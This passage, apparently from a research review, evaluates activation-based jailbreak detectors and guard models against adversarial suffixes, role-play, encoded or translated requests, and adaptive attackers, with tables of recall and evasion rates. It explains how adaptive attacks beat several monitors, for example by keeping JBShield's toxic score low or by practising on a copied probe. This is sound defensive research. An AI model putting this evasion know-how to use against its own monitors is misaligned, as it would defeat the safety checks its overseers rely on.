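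The researchers tested 12 attacks on 100 harmful requests from HarmBench. The table shows the average share of attacks that still produced a harmful answer. For comparison, it includes Qwen3Guard, a guard model that read only the prompt.

| Protected model | No defence | Qwen3Guard | TrajGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 52% | 7% | 2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57% | 8% | 4% |
| Mistral-7B | 75% | 9% | 10% |
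| Vicuna-7B | 75% | 8% | 5% |

On the larger Qwen3-32B, about 5% of attacks succeeded with TrajGuard in place. The paper's text gives this as 0.05%, apparently a fraction printed as a percentage. TrajGuard did better than Qwen3Guard on three of the four smaller models, but it used the answer as well as the prompt. A guard model that also read the answer would have been a closer comparison.

### How much the judge contributes

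The activations and the judge do different jobs. Liu and colleagues compared the full system with versions that lacked one of them, using harmless prompts from XSTest and Alpaca on Vicuna-7B:

| Version | Extra harmless prompts blocked | Added time per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Activations without the judge | 18.4% | 0.8 ms |
| Judge every 40 tokens, without activations | 1.0% | 750 ms |
| Both | 1.0% | 190 ms |

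Without the judge, TrajGuard would block far too many harmless prompts for a chat service. The developer sets the threshold at the 99.5th percentile of scores during harmless answers, but the score has many chances to cross it during a 128-token answer, so a rate of 0.5% per token can become a much higher rate per answer. XSTest's alarming wording must also contribute. TrajGuard called the judge 0.47 times per XSTest prompt but only 0.06 times per Alpaca prompt, which suggests that harmless answers about dangerous-sounding subjects also move towards the harmful region.

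On harmless prompts, then, monitoring the activations mainly saves time, because the judge runs only after an alarm. Monitoring matters more for recall, because an attack that raises no alarm never reaches the judge. On Vicuna, adversarial suffixes succeeded 98% of the time without a defence and never with TrajGuard, so the activations must have triggered an alarm for nearly all of these attacks.

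Attacks can also succeed because the judge makes mistakes. Liu and colleagues used the protected model itself as the judge, and it evidently approved some harmful answers. When they replaced it with a version of Qwen3Guard trained on other examples of the two hardest attacks, the success rates of those attacks on Vicuna fell from 13% and 16% to 7% and 0%.

Choosing how many high-scoring tokens trigger an alarm involves another trade-off, between missed attacks and false alarms. On Vicuna, raising an alarm after one high score let 2% of attacks succeed but blocked an extra 8.9% of harmless prompts. Waiting for five high scores in a row blocked only an extra 0.8% of harmless prompts but let 10% of attacks succeed.

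### What waiting for the answer gains and costs

Even when a prompt conceals its purpose, an answer that helps someone cause harm has to contain the harmful information. In Liu and colleagues' tests, the activations of many jailbreaks still overlapped with those of harmless prompts at the end of the prompt. They moved towards the harmful region as the model generated its answer, almost at once on Vicuna-7B but only after more than 37 tokens on Llama-2-7B. This agrees with the earlier findings on persona attacks, rewriting attacks and requests split into fragments.

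The researchers expect the same of encoded requests, because the model has to work out their meaning to answer them. The evidence for this is weaker, because TrajGuard only about halved the average success rate of cipher attacks across the four smaller models, from 29% to 14%. Some cipher prompts also ask for an encoded answer, which could make the harm harder for a judge to recognise.

The main drawback of waiting is that the model produces some text before it is stopped. For most attacks, TrajGuard stopped the model after an average of 18 to 33 tokens, or very roughly 15 to 25 words. In one example, Llama-2-7B had agreed to write a tutorial on manipulating people and had restated the subject, but had given no instructions. DeepInception, an attack that nests a request inside layers of fiction, took about 86 tokens on average to stop, which is long enough for the model to give some real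 instructions.

An operator can keep this text from the user by delaying the display. At 50 tokens per second, holding back 33 tokens would delay the answer by about 0.7 seconds, and holding back 86 would delay it by 1.7 seconds. These delays are based on an average attack, so attacks that take more tokens to detect would require longer ones. The operator also pays for any text the model generates before the alarm.

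## Results on adversarial suffixes, role-play and disguised text

Suffixes, role-play and disguised text differ from ordinary prompts in different ways, so a detector can do well on one type and fail on another, which an average over many attacks can hide. This section covers only existing attacks that nobody had designed to evade the detector being tested.

### Eight detectors and ten attacks

Zhang and colleagues made the broadest comparison, covering four models and ten attacks. Their detector, MTK, came first in most of the 40 combinations.

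Two of the ten attacks use suffixes. GCG is the standard automated search for them, and SAA puts a suffix found by random search into a handwritten template. Five use fluent language: AutoDAN, jailbreaks that people shared online (many of them personas), persuasive prompts, and PAIR and TAP, in which a language model keeps rewriting the request. Two disguise the request. DrAttack splits it into pieces for the model to reassemble, and the other translates it into Zulu. The tenth, JailJudge, is a benchmark of mixed attacks.

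The table gives AUROCs in percent, averaged over the four models.

| Detector | Approach | GCG | SAA | Five fluent attacks | DrAttack | Zulu | JailJudge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | Outlier detection on ranks, with harmful references | 96 | 92 | 94 | 96 | 93 | 93 |
| HSF | Learned harmful region | 67 | 69 | 77 | 90 | 51 | 56 |
| SaP | Learned harmful region | 68 | 59 | 61 | 62 | 52 | 60 |
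| HiddenDetect | Closeness to refusal | 84 | 51 | 77 | 79 | 79 | 85 |
| SelfDefend | A language model reads the text | 94 | 95 | 87 | 72 | 88 | 62 |
| GradSafe | Gradients | 75 | 25 | 64 | 49 | 47 | 57 |
| GradCuff | Gradients | 58 | 40 | 61 | 56 | 65 | 63 |
| SmoothLLM | Answers to altered copies | 76 | 55 | 59 | 41 | 86 | 69 |

MTK came first in 18 of the 20 combinations with fluent attacks and 6 of the 8 with disguised ones, but only 4 of the 8 with suffixes. Its scores hardly varied between attack types. If MTK relied mainly on detecting strange text, it should have done worse on fluent attacks, so its 800 harmful reference prompts probably provide much of its signal. The comparison includes no activation detector fitted only to harmless prompts, so it doesn't test pure one-class detection.

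The comparison was probably unfair to HiddenDetect, which read layers 16 to 29 of every model. Hua and colleagues list the same range for a version of LLaVA built on Vicuna-7B. HiddenDetect averaged 90% on Vicuna-7B but only 58 to 79% on the other three models, so choosing a range for each model might well have raised its scores.

The choice of harmless prompts may matter even more. In Zhang and colleagues' test of alarming wording, GradCuff and SmoothLLM caught 90% and 95% of suffix attacks on Llama-2 while flagging about 5% of Dolly's prompts, which implies AUROCs of at least 85% and 89%. In the ten-attack comparison, the same detectors had AUROCs of only 57% and 55% on the same model and attack method. The most obvious difference is that this comparison's harmless prompts included real user prompts from ToxicChat.

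### Adversarial suffixes

A one-class detector should easily flag adversarial suffixes, because gibberish is rare in ordinary prompts. Suffixes are harder to catch with a detector trained on plain harmful requests, because they weaken some of the signals that such requests produce. A score based on refusal should become the least reliable.

The simplest outlier detector for text is a perplexity filter, which flags text that a language model finds improbable. Zhang and colleagues, the JBShield team (a different group from MTK's), compared their detector with a perplexity filter and Llama Guard on nine attacks against five models. The table gives the percentage of attacks caught, averaged over the models.

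| Attack | Type | JBShield | Perplexity filter | Llama Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | Suffix | 94 | 65 | 63 |
| SAA | Suffix in a template | 98 | 0 | 77 |
| AutoDAN | Role-play | 98 | 7 | 62 |
| Jailbreaks shared online | Mostly role-play | 88 | 1 | 57 |
| PAIR | Fluent rewriting | 87 | 0 | 68 |
| DrAttack | Split request | 94 | 0 | 76 |
| Puzzler | Clues in place of the request | 96 | 0 | 66 |
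| Zulu | Translation | 97 | 95 | 42 |
| Base64 | Encoding | 98 | 0 | 48 |

The JBShield paper labels these figures as accuracy, but most make sense only as recall. The test had equal numbers of attacks and harmless prompts, so a detector that flagged nothing would have been 50% accurate, yet many of the filter's scores are 0%. JBShield also had a large advantage because its developers calibrated it on 30 examples of the same attack before each test.

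The perplexity filter caught between 33% and 85% of GCG attacks, depending on the model, with a false positive rate of about 5%, inferred from its F1 scores. It caught no SAA attacks, so an attacker can get a suffix past the filter without knowing it exists. SAA's handwritten template is ordinary English, which probably keeps the perplexity of the whole prompt low enough to pass.

Detectors that read activations didn't rely on the whole prompt looking strange, but their results varied widely between models. On GCG attacks, HiddenDetect's AUROC was 61% for Llama-3 and 99% for Mistral. On SAA attacks against Llama-3, HiddenDetect's AUROC was 8.8% and HSF's was 0.2%, which means HSF scored almost every attack as safer than almost every harmless prompt.

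This result shows an advantage of outlier detection, which can flag unusually low scores as well as unusually high ones. Suppose the developer kept HSF's score but set cutoffs that flag the 2.5% of harmless prompts with the highest scores and the 2.5% with the lowest. An AUROC of 0.2% means that, on average, an attack scores above only 0.2% of harmless prompts. At most about a tenth of attacks could then score above the lower cutoff, so the detector would catch at least 90% of them at a 5% false positive rate. The activations clearly contained information about the attack, but the classifier had learned to score attacks as less harmful than harmless prompts.

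That calculation is hypothetical. None of these studies compares a pure one-class activation detector with a learned harmful region on the same suffix attacks, model and false positive rate. The comparison between JBShield and the perplexity filter is fairly close to such a test, but the filter uses text rather than activations, and JBShield had been given examples of the attack.

### Role-play and other fluent attacks

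A one-class detector should do worse on role-play, because a harmful story can use the same language as a harmless one. A classifier should do better if the model still represents the request as harmful inside the story. However, a classifier whose training data includes role-play only in attacks may learn to flag all role-play.

As expected, the perplexity filter did badly, catching 7% of AutoDAN attacks and about 1% of jailbreaks shared online. HSF and HiddenDetect had similar averages over the five fluent attacks but failed on different ones. HSF's AUROC was 54% on AutoDAN and 85% on the shared jailbreaks, while HiddenDetect's was 85% and 59%. MTK had its lowest average, 91%, on persuasive prompts.

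Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Alert*, tested whether a harmful region learned without any jailbreaks could catch fluent attacks. Their detector, also called Alert, trains only on harmless prompts and plain harmful requests. It reads the fourth layer of the model, but not the activation that most detectors use. Part of each layer computes

h = (W_c x) ⊙ σ(W_g x)

where x is the input to this part of the layer, W_c and W_g are matrices of learned weights, σ is a fixed function, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate. Lin and colleagues looked for coordinates in which jailbreaks resembled plain harmful requests but harmless prompts didn't. They found many in each of the two factors but few in the layer's final output. They say this is because a coordinate that is large in one factor is usually not large in the other, so multiplying them hides the signal.

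Alert trains one classifier on each factor and averages their outputs. It gets a single vector for the prompt by averaging over the tokens, giving less weight to tokens farther from the average token in the training prompts. A token 2 units farther away than another gets about a seventh of the weight. Alert therefore discounts unusual tokens, which a one-class detector would treat as evidence of an attack.

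The researchers made jailbreaks from three collections of harmful requests and tested Alert on Llama-3, Vicuna and Mistral. Their accuracies and F1 scores imply that Alert caught 566 of 624 AutoDAN attacks, or 91%, and flagged about 8% of harmless prompts. Alert did worst on Vicuna with XSTest prompts, catching 26 of 40 AutoDAN attacks and flagging 11 of 39 harmless prompts.

On Llama-3, a classifier trained on the fourth layer's ordinary activations, averaged over all tokens, caught no AutoDAN attacks. Switching to the two factors raised accuracy from 49% to 94%, and weighting the tokens raised it to 98%. This is good evidence that a detector trained on plain requests can catch role-play attacks if it reads the right part of the model. But the harmless test prompts weren't in role-play wrappers, so Alert might still flag harmless fiction.

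JBShield's developers did test this. They took 850 AutoDAN prompts and replaced the harmful requests with harmless ones, leaving the role-play in place.

| Model | AutoDAN attacks caught | Harmless versions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 98% | 3% |
| Llama-3-8B | 97% | 7% |
| Vicuna-7B | 97% | 9% |
| Mistral-7B | 97% | 81% |
| Vicuna-13B | 99% | 81% |

On the first three models, JBShield separated harmful role-play from harmless role-play very well. This is the strongest result for a learned harmful region on this type of attack, and much better than Latent Guard's near-chance performance on matched wrappers. On Mistral and Vicuna-13B, however, JBShield mostly detected the wrapper. In Mistral, the words most closely associated with the difference between AutoDAN prompts and harmless ones included "character" and "persona" as well as "caution", so the wrapper alone may have been enough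 to activate the toxic direction. Recall did not reveal this problem because it showed no difference between the five models.

JBShield's false positive rate was also high on some ordinary prompts. On Mistral, its recall of 84% and F1 score of 86% for jailbreaks shared online imply that it flagged about 11% of harmless prompts from Alpaca. Its developers also tested it on shared jailbreaks that had worked on all five models, using 30 for calibration and 70 for testing. Its reported accuracy was 79% to 88%.

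None of these studies compares the two approaches fairly on role-play. A fair comparison would test a one-class detector and a classifier on the same attacks and the same harmless stories, with thresholds set so that both flag the same number of those stories.

### Disguised text

Encoded or translated requests are far from ordinary English, so a one-class detector should catch them, but it would probably also flag harmless text in the same encoding or language. A classifier trained on English requests could miss disguised ones, particularly if it reads a layer where the activations don't yet represent the text's meaning. Sometimes the harm may be clear only in the model's answer.

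The perplexity filter got its best result, 95%, on the Zulu prompts. JBShield detected 97% of them, and MTK's average AUROC was 93%. HSF and SaP were close to chance on average, although SaP's AUROC ranged from 25% on Vicuna to 89% on Llama-2. Llama Guard did worse on Zulu and Base64 than on any other attack.

None of these tests included harmless prompts in Zulu, so a detector that flagged every prompt in a foreign language would have scored very well, even though it would block everyone who wrote in Zulu. Outlier scores can produce this kind of error, as when the MOOD monitor flagged harmless prompts in Swahili.

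JBShield is meant to detect harm, but it may have recognised some disguised prompts by their language or encoding instead. In Mistral, the words associated with its toxic direction included "translate" and "Translation" for Zulu prompts, and "decode" for Base64 prompts. On Vicuna-13B, JBShield caught 99% of the Zulu prompts, but when its developers tried 50 of these prompts on the undefended model, none of them worked. If that was because the model couldn't understand Zulu well enough to help, there was probably little harmful meaning in its activations to detect, and JBShield would have been recognising the language.

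Counting every attack prompt equally is a problem because a service gains little from blocking an attack that its model can't understand. For example, only 12% of Zulu prompts worked on Vicuna-7B, compared with 52% on Llama-3. Reporting recall separately for successful attacks would make the results more useful.

The perplexity filter caught none of the Base64 text, although Base64 looks at least as strange as Zulu to a person. Evidently, the language model that scores the text can assign odd-looking text a high enough probability to keep its perplexity below the threshold. JBShield caught 98% of the Base64 text, but it had again been given 30 examples first.

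On DrAttack, which splits a request into pieces, MTK's AUROC was 96% and HSF's was 90%, while SelfDefend's was only 72%. SelfDefend asks GPT-3.5 to judge the prompt's text. The activation detectors may have done better because the protected model had started to put the pieces back together. They may also have responded only to DrAttack's unusual format. Testing them on harmless requests in the same format would show whether they did.

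The same doubt applies to Alert's results on CodeChameleon, which hides a request in a coding task. Lin and colleagues' figures imply that Alert caught 623 of the 624 attacks at the fourth layer, where the model has probably done little decoding. Alert may have detected harmful words that remained in the prompt, or just the presence of code. This result therefore doesn't conflict with the finding that another code attack, CodeAttack, produced neither a harmfulness nor a refusal signal at layer 27 of Llama-3.1.

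A harmful request can also be disguised as an image of text, as in FigStep. Here Hua and colleagues did compare the two approaches on the same attack, model and harmless prompts. With LLaVA, the AUROCs were:

| Detector | Approach | AUROC on FigStep |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | One-class, LLaVA's activations | 99.6% |
| Nearest neighbours | One-class, LLaVA's activations | 98.1% |
| JailDAM | One-class, CLIP embeddings | 96.1% |
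| HiddenDetect | Closeness to refusal, LLaVA's activations | 57.7% |

One-class detection did much better than HiddenDetect, but all the harmless prompts in this test came from MM-Vet, the same dataset as its training prompts, an advantage HiddenDetect didn't have. The comparison also used AUROC, which doesn't show how the detectors would perform at a strict threshold.

Zhang and colleagues got nearly the opposite result with LLaVA, MM-Vet and images of text, where HiddenDetect's AUROC was 88% and JailDAM's was 67%. They ran JailDAM's published code on their own dataset, and the training data or attack images may have differed between the two papers. Because the results reversed so sharply, neither ranking is good evidence about which approach better detects disguised text.

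### Attacks missing from the training data

A learned harmful region is most useful if it also covers attacks that the developer hasn't seen. JBShield's results depended heavily on whether its training data included jailbreaks. Lin and colleagues tested it under Alert's rule of no jailbreaks in the training data, and it detected no attacks in 23 of 27 combinations of model, attack and dataset. This was a harsh test, because JBShield needs jailbreaks to find its jailbreak direction.

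Calibrating JBShield on a few examples of one attack helped a great deal in detecting others. Its developers calibrated it on one attack and tested it on another, using Mistral. The reported accuracy was usually above 84%, and it was above 90% on AutoDAN, Zulu and Base64 whichever attack they had used for calibration. JBShield transferred better than the probes that Kirch and colleagues trained to predict which jailbreaks succeed, but it had the easier task of telling attacks from harmless prompts.

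Puzzler was the exception. Accuracy stayed around 75%, but the F1 score fell below 20%. The developers attribute this to false positives and suggest that Puzzler activates the toxic direction to a different degree from other attacks. A detector calibrated on the wrong attack can therefore flag too many harmless prompts as well as miss attacks.

Hua and colleagues included two families of attack from the JailbreakV-28K collection in the training data for their contrastive detectors, MCD and KCD, and held out a third, FigStep, for testing. Only 150 of the 900 harmful test prompts were FigStep attacks, and another 200 were plain harmful requests from XSTest. The AUROCs of 98.6% for MCD and 97.7% for KCD therefore mostly measure performance on prompts other than FigStep attacks.

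The overall results still put a lower limit on recall for FigStep. MCD missed 2.8% of the 900 harmful prompts, or about 25. Even if all of these were FigStep attacks, MCD would have caught 125 of the 150, or 83%. KCD missed about 53, which gives a minimum of 65% by the same calculation. These are respectable results for an unseen attack, though both detectors also flagged many harmless prompts.

Multi-turn attacks were much harder to detect. Hua and colleagues took theirs from SafeMTData, and both contrastive detectors failed when the training data contained no examples of these attacks. The researchers then added up to 50 examples and tested the detectors on 100 other conversations, repeating each test five times. Performance on LLaVA improved sharply after only 5 to 10 examples, and the detectors remained reliable on the original datasets.

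The researchers argue that this happens because the information about safety lies in only a few dimensions, so a handful of examples is enough to locate a new attack. For KCD, the improvement probably came from retraining the network that compresses the activations. KCD measures the distance to the 50th-nearest harmful example, so with only 10 new examples, at least 40 of the nearest 50 must be older ones. The retrained network must have moved multi-turn attacks closer to the older harmful examples, or farther from the harmless ones.

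The network may have learned to detect multi-turn attacks from the format of the conversations. The harmless data in the main benchmark were mostly single instructions and questions about images. If the training data contained no harmless multi-turn conversations, the network could reduce its errors by treating any long exchange as an attack. Good results on the original datasets wouldn't reveal this. Google's most sensitive probes raised false alarms on harmless conversations that resembled attacks. A developer who adds 10 multi-turn attacks should therefore also add harmless conversations of similar length and topic, and measure false alarms on others like them.

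## Attackers who adapt to the detector

An adaptive attacker knows about the detector, or can query it, and looks for a prompt that gets a harmful answer without being flagged. The attacks in the previous section were not designed to evade the detector being tested. *Beyond AUROC* calls adaptive attackers a stronger threat and does not test against them.

### What an attacker may know

An attacker with full access has the model's weights and activations, as well as the detector and its threshold. This is realistic when a company builds its service on an openly released model and a published detector. The attacker can test prompts on a private copy for as long as it takes, and the operator sees only the final prompt.

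An attacker with query access can only send prompts and see what comes back. Even if the service never reveals its detector's scores, the attacker learns from a blocked prompt that the attempt failed. But every attempt also leaves a record in the operator's system.

Many attackers fall in between. They have a copy of the model and know how the operator built the detector, but don't have the detector itself. Lacking the detector is only a small obstacle for most of the methods described so far, since the attacker can train a similar one on the same public data.

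### What each kind of detector leaves open

An attack succeeds only if it puts the model in a state that leads to a harmful answer and that the detector doesn't flag. The two kinds of detector fail to flag different states.

A detector that learns a harmful region doesn't flag anything outside it, including harmful states that its training examples didn't cover. A linear probe restricts an activation in only one direction, so if the activation has 4,096 coordinates, the attacker can vary it freely in the other 4,095 directions. SaP with forty planes restricts at most forty directions. Adding labelled examples improves detection only near those examples.

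An attacker can evade a one-class detector only with states that look ordinary. In the two-dimensional example, the classifier does not flag points in half of the plane, while the one-class detector does not flag points in a disc of radius 2.45. An attack at (1,4) already evades the classifier but would have to move into the disc to evade the one-class detector.

This is a tighter constraint, but in thousands of dimensions the one-class detector limits each direction only loosely. Take the earlier cloud with 4,096 independent directions, where a harmless prompt's squared distance from the centre averages 4,096. A threshold that flags 5% of harmless prompts sits at about 4,250. An attack that looked typical in every other direction could therefore shift by about 12 standard deviations in the harmful direction before it reached the threshold. A linear probe along that direction, also set to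 flag 5% of harmless prompts, would flag the attack at 1.64 standard deviations.

Bailey, Serrano and colleagues (2026) found in *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* that attackers can evade both outlier detectors and detectors that learn harmful regions. This suggests that a model can give harmful answers even when its activations look ordinary. Attacks that evaded an outlier detector also tended to evade probes that read the prompt, but the reverse was not true.

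The geometry suggests that the outlier detector is harder to evade than a probe. Almost all of the harmless cluster lies on the harmless side of the probe's boundary, so an attack that gets inside the cluster usually passes the probe too. An attack that only crosses the boundary could end up anywhere on the harmless side, and most of that space is far from the cluster. Adding a probe may therefore do little against an attacker who can already evade the outlier detector.

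### Five detectors under direct attack

Zhang and colleagues, who developed MTK, ran the broadest adaptive comparison. They assumed an attacker with full access and adapted a suffix attack separately to each of five detectors. They set each detector's threshold to flag about 5% of ordinary harmless prompts. The first column of numbers shows each detector's recall on suffix attacks that were not designed to evade it.

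| Detector | Ordinary attacks caught, Llama-2-7B | Adaptive attacks caught, Llama-2-7B | Adaptive attacks caught, Vicuna-7B | Adaptive attacks that got through, Llama-2-7B | Adaptive attacks that got through, Vicuna-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiddenDetect | 83% | 4% | 0% | 78% | 90% |
| SaP | 73% | 0% | 0% | 62% | 92% |
| HSF | 38% | 28% | 0% | 48% | 90% |
| GradSafe | 71% | 12% | 0% | 50% | 81% |
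| MTK | 95% | 76% | 85% | 17% | 13% |

The last two columns combine two things that an attacker needs. An attack that passes the detector but gets a refusal does no harm, and neither does one that would have worked but for the detector. Zhang and colleagues therefore multiply the share of attacks that get a harmful answer by the share that the detector misses:

share that gets through = attack success × (1 − recall)

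Against MTK on Llama-2, 72% of the attacks got a harmful answer, and MTK missed 24% of all attacks. If success and detection are unrelated, about 17% of the attacks (0.72 × 0.24) both got a harmful answer and escaped detection. The true share could be as high as 24% if MTK mostly missed attacks that worked, or close to zero if it mostly missed attacks that failed.

HiddenDetect, SaP and HSF each rely on a learned representation of harm or refusal, and all three fell to zero on Vicuna. MTK is an outlier detector, although its ranks depend on harmful reference prompts. The result fits the geometric argument, but MTK differs from the other detectors in several ways, and the test can't show which difference mattered.

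Zhang and colleagues also tried 27 variants of their attack on MTK. At worst, 19% of attacks both evaded MTK and got a harmful answer. In one variant MTK's recall fell to 29%, but only 21% of those attacks got a harmful answer, so about 15% did both. Evading MTK that well seems to have removed most of the attack's ability to get harmful answers.

### JBShield's zero

The JBShield paper tested an adaptive suffix attack on Llama-3-8B and reported that none of the attack prompts got through. *Revisiting JBShield* repeated the test with a stronger attack. Across five versions of this attack, an average of 46% of the prompts got a harmful answer without being flagged, and the most successful version reached 53%. These are shares of the prompts that the search managed to produce. As a share of all the requests it started from, the average is about 43%. Recalibrating JBShield with 10 to 50 examples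 didn't help, as between 44% and 64% still got through.

JBShield flags a prompt only when its jailbreak and toxic scores are both high, and the attack exploited this rule. Every successful prompt still had a high jailbreak score but passed because its toxic score was low.

JBShield has a second component, which is meant to steer the model back to refusing. With it in place, 24% to 31% of the attack prompts still succeeded.

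The same paper also reports attacks on its own detector, RTV, which looks for outliers among similarities to the refusal direction. The best attack with full access succeeded on 7% of requests and took 13 times as much computation as the attack on JBShield. The attacks weakened refusal about 95% of the time, so nearly all the failed attacks failed because RTV detected them.

With seven successes in 100 requests, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 14%. Running the same search for longer would probably add few successes, because although most attempts used up their computing budget, the successful ones finished in about a third of the average time. A better search could still succeed more often, as one did against JBShield.

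### How much the results can bear

Both strong results come from people testing their own defence. They had every reason to test it properly, but JBShield's developers presumably did too. A more extreme case is one test in *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models* (2026), which allowed the attack only very small changes to 20 prompts. The detector's average score moved from 3.681 to 3.675, with the boundary at zero, and its recall stayed perfect. Because the attack barely moved the score, the test shows almost nothing about what a serious attacker could do.

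MTK is unusually hard to test because its score depends on ranks, which change in jumps. Gradient-based attacks therefore can't optimise against it directly, as they can with HiddenDetect or SaP, and Zhang and colleagues had to attack approximations instead. *Learning to Verify* (2026) warns that a defence can look robust only because the attack couldn't optimise against it, and recommends using varied attacks to check for this. MTK might be robust, or the approximations might have been too inaccurate to guide the attacks.

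Each variant may also have been tested on only a few prompts. The paper describes a test set with 500 attacks, but most of the recall figures for the 27 variants, including the 76%, match multiples of 1/21, which would be consistent with about 21 prompts per variant. If the detector caught 16 of 21, the true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 89%.

Even without an adaptive attack, MTK did much worse in an outside test than its developers reported. In *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026) replayed streams of prompts containing 1,729 attacks that had worked on Llama-2-7B, and MTK blocked about 40% of the attacks. This doesn't directly contradict the developers' figures, because the attacks came from a different set of methods and the thresholds may have differed. But it suggests that MTK's recall depends a lot on who chooses the attacks.

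Nearly all of this evidence concerns suffixes, and a real attacker can pick another method. RTV caught only 58% of the fluent prompts from PAIR, even though nobody had adapted them to RTV. The 7% is therefore the success rate of the best suffix attack the researchers tried, not an upper limit on what gets past RTV.

The models, Llama-2-7B and Vicuna-7B from 2023 and Llama-3-8B from 2024, are also small and old by current standards. A larger model might help the detector by representing harm more consistently, or help the attacker by having more ways to represent the same request.

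### Evidence from production systems

The best evidence on large models comes from Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic, who paid people to try to break their classifiers through ordinary queries. Participants tried to find a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They spent about 1,736 hours and made 198,000 attempts on the final system, which protects Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a probe and a fine-tuned language model.

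The attackers found one serious weakness, meaning an attack that got the model to answer more than five of the eight questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. It took 30 hours to find. Nobody found an attack that got the model to answer all eight at that level.

This is strong evidence that the system is hard to break by hand, but weaker evidence that the probe made it harder. Attackers found five serious weaknesses in 569,000 attempts on the previous version, which had no probe. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would turn up 1.7 on average, so finding one is well within chance. Experts outside the paid programme also found universal jailbreaks for the version without the probe, using automated tools and a lot of effort, so people in the paid programme had missed some weaknesses.

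The system also examines the answer and checks some exchanges as text, so its record can't be credited to activations alone, let alone to one particular method of drawing a boundary around them.

Kramár and colleagues, who built probes for Gemini, say their techniques don't significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive attacks. They cite recent work arguing that doing so may be impossible. They present probes as one layer of protection alongside others, such as measures aimed at individual users.

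### Checking for consistency across layers

MTK and RTV are both based on the idea that an attacker can disguise a prompt more easily at one layer than at all of them. The attacks on JBShield provide some evidence for this, because their activations drifted back towards those of harmful prompts in the later layers.

Reading many layers isn't enough by itself. HiddenDetect also does this, and it caught almost nothing, probably because an attacker can lower its total score without making each layer look normal. MTK and RTV can flag a prompt for an unusual combination of readings.

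*Revisiting JBShield* gives another reason for RTV's robustness. To get an answer, the attacker has to suppress the refusal signal, and the paper argues that this pushes the prompt away from the pattern that harmless prompts show. If this is right, the attacker couldn't engineer away the conflict between getting an answer and evading the detector.

The explanation fits poorly with the paper's own plots, though. In them, plain harmful requests lie on the negative side and harmless prompts on the positive side, with the attacks on JBShield near zero at layer 18. Suppressing refusal seems to have moved those attacks towards the harmless prompts. A simpler explanation is that the attacker has to match 15 readings at once and can't fully control what the later layers do. Testing an adaptive attack on a version of RTV that uses only layer 18 would help to decide between the two explanations, since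 that layer alone was enough to detect almost all of the attacks designed for JBShield.

### Keeping the detector secret

An attacker can copy an ordinary probe because anyone who trains one on the same model finds roughly the same direction. Aremu, Ognev and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking*, propose choosing the direction at random and keeping it secret. The operator fine-tunes the model so that its activations point along a secret direction w during harmful answers and the opposite way during harmless ones. For each answer, the detector computes

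cos(h_t, w)

at every token t, where h_t is the activation, and averages the results with more weight on later tokens. (It adds up the cosines if it reads several layers.) This is still a learned harmful region, but the operator has decided where it goes.

Random directions in a space with many dimensions are nearly at right angles. With 4,096 coordinates, the cosine of the angle between two of them has a standard deviation of about 0.016. An attacker who evades a detector with one secret direction, or key, should therefore learn little about how to evade a detector with a different key.

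Aremu and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-7B with AutoDAN. The adaptive attacker knew the whole method except the key and practised on a substitute detector. The table shows the share of harmful answers each monitor missed at a 1% false positive rate.

| Monitor | What it reads | Missed, ordinary AutoDAN | Missed, adaptive AutoDAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | Text | 90% | 85% |
| Qwen3Guard | Text | 88% | 79% |
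| Ordinary probe | Activations | 75% | 93% |
| Activation watermark | Activations | 68% | 37% |

Against the ordinary probe, practising on a home-made copy raised the attacker's success rate from 75% to 93%. With the watermark, practising on the wrong key lowered the success rate to 37%, and evading several wrong keys worked no better. Of the 16 prompts that evaded four other keys, 6 also evaded a fifth.

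But if adapting makes an attack less effective, a sensible attacker will use the ordinary version, which the watermark missed 68% of the time. If each monitor is judged by its worse figure, the watermark is still the best of the four, but its lead over the next best shrinks from 42 percentage points to 20. The two columns may not be strictly comparable, because the tests selected their harmful answers differently.

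Keeping the key secret also limits how the operator can respond to an alarm. If the operator blocks flagged answers, each block gives the attacker a hint about the key. Aremu and colleagues assumed in their test that the attacker never learns whether the detector fired, and they make no claim about attackers who can query it. The method suits an operator who records alarms without revealing them and investigates later, but by then the attacker has already received the harmful answer.

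Fine-tuning also lowered the model's scores slightly, by 2.2 points on a coding benchmark and 1.7 points on a set of school maths problems. The 37% was an average over pairs of keys, and individual pairs ranged from 24% to 59%. The researchers suspect that some harmful answers hardly trigger the watermark under any key.

### Testing traffic in batches

All of these detectors judge one prompt or one conversation at a time. *Adaptive and interpretable two-sample test as a batch-level tool for AI safety*, presented at ICML 2026, proposes applying one-class detection to a whole batch of prompts. The test compares the batch's activations with those from attack-free traffic and returns a score and the features that differ. On a collection of jailbreaks for Llama 3, it detected attacks significantly better than standard two-sample tests.

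A batch can reveal shifts that are too small to notice in any one prompt. Suppose each attack raises some measurement by one standard deviation on average, which is far too little to justify blocking a user. In a batch of n prompts where a share q are attacks, the batch average rises by q standard deviations, while its random variation is about 1/√n standard deviations. The shift is q√n times the random variation. With 10,000 prompts and 5% attacks, that ratio is 5, which is very unlikely to occur by chance.

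If 0.1% of prompts are attacks, it is only 0.1, and the operator would need 25 million prompts to bring it back to 5. The paper identifies this dilution as one of the main difficulties. Testing for a small group of unusual prompts, instead of a change in the average, might take fewer prompts, but rare attacks would still be hard to detect.

Grouping prompts by account partly avoids the dilution. An attacker with query access usually needs many attempts, and if 30 of an account's last 40 prompts were attempts, the shift would be 4.7 times the random variation. Repeated attempts also give an ordinary detector more chances. With a recall of 76%, it would miss all of five independent attempts less than 0.1% of the time. Neither grouping prompts nor having more chances helps against an attacker with full access, who can test prompts privately and send only the finished one.

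An attacker can also divide the work among many accounts or conversations. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) tested a monitor that stores information across conversations. The researchers hid attacks on computer systems in 10 or 100 times as much harmless traffic, and this monitor caught them more often and earlier than one without memory. The researchers say the monitor helps but doesn't solve the problem.

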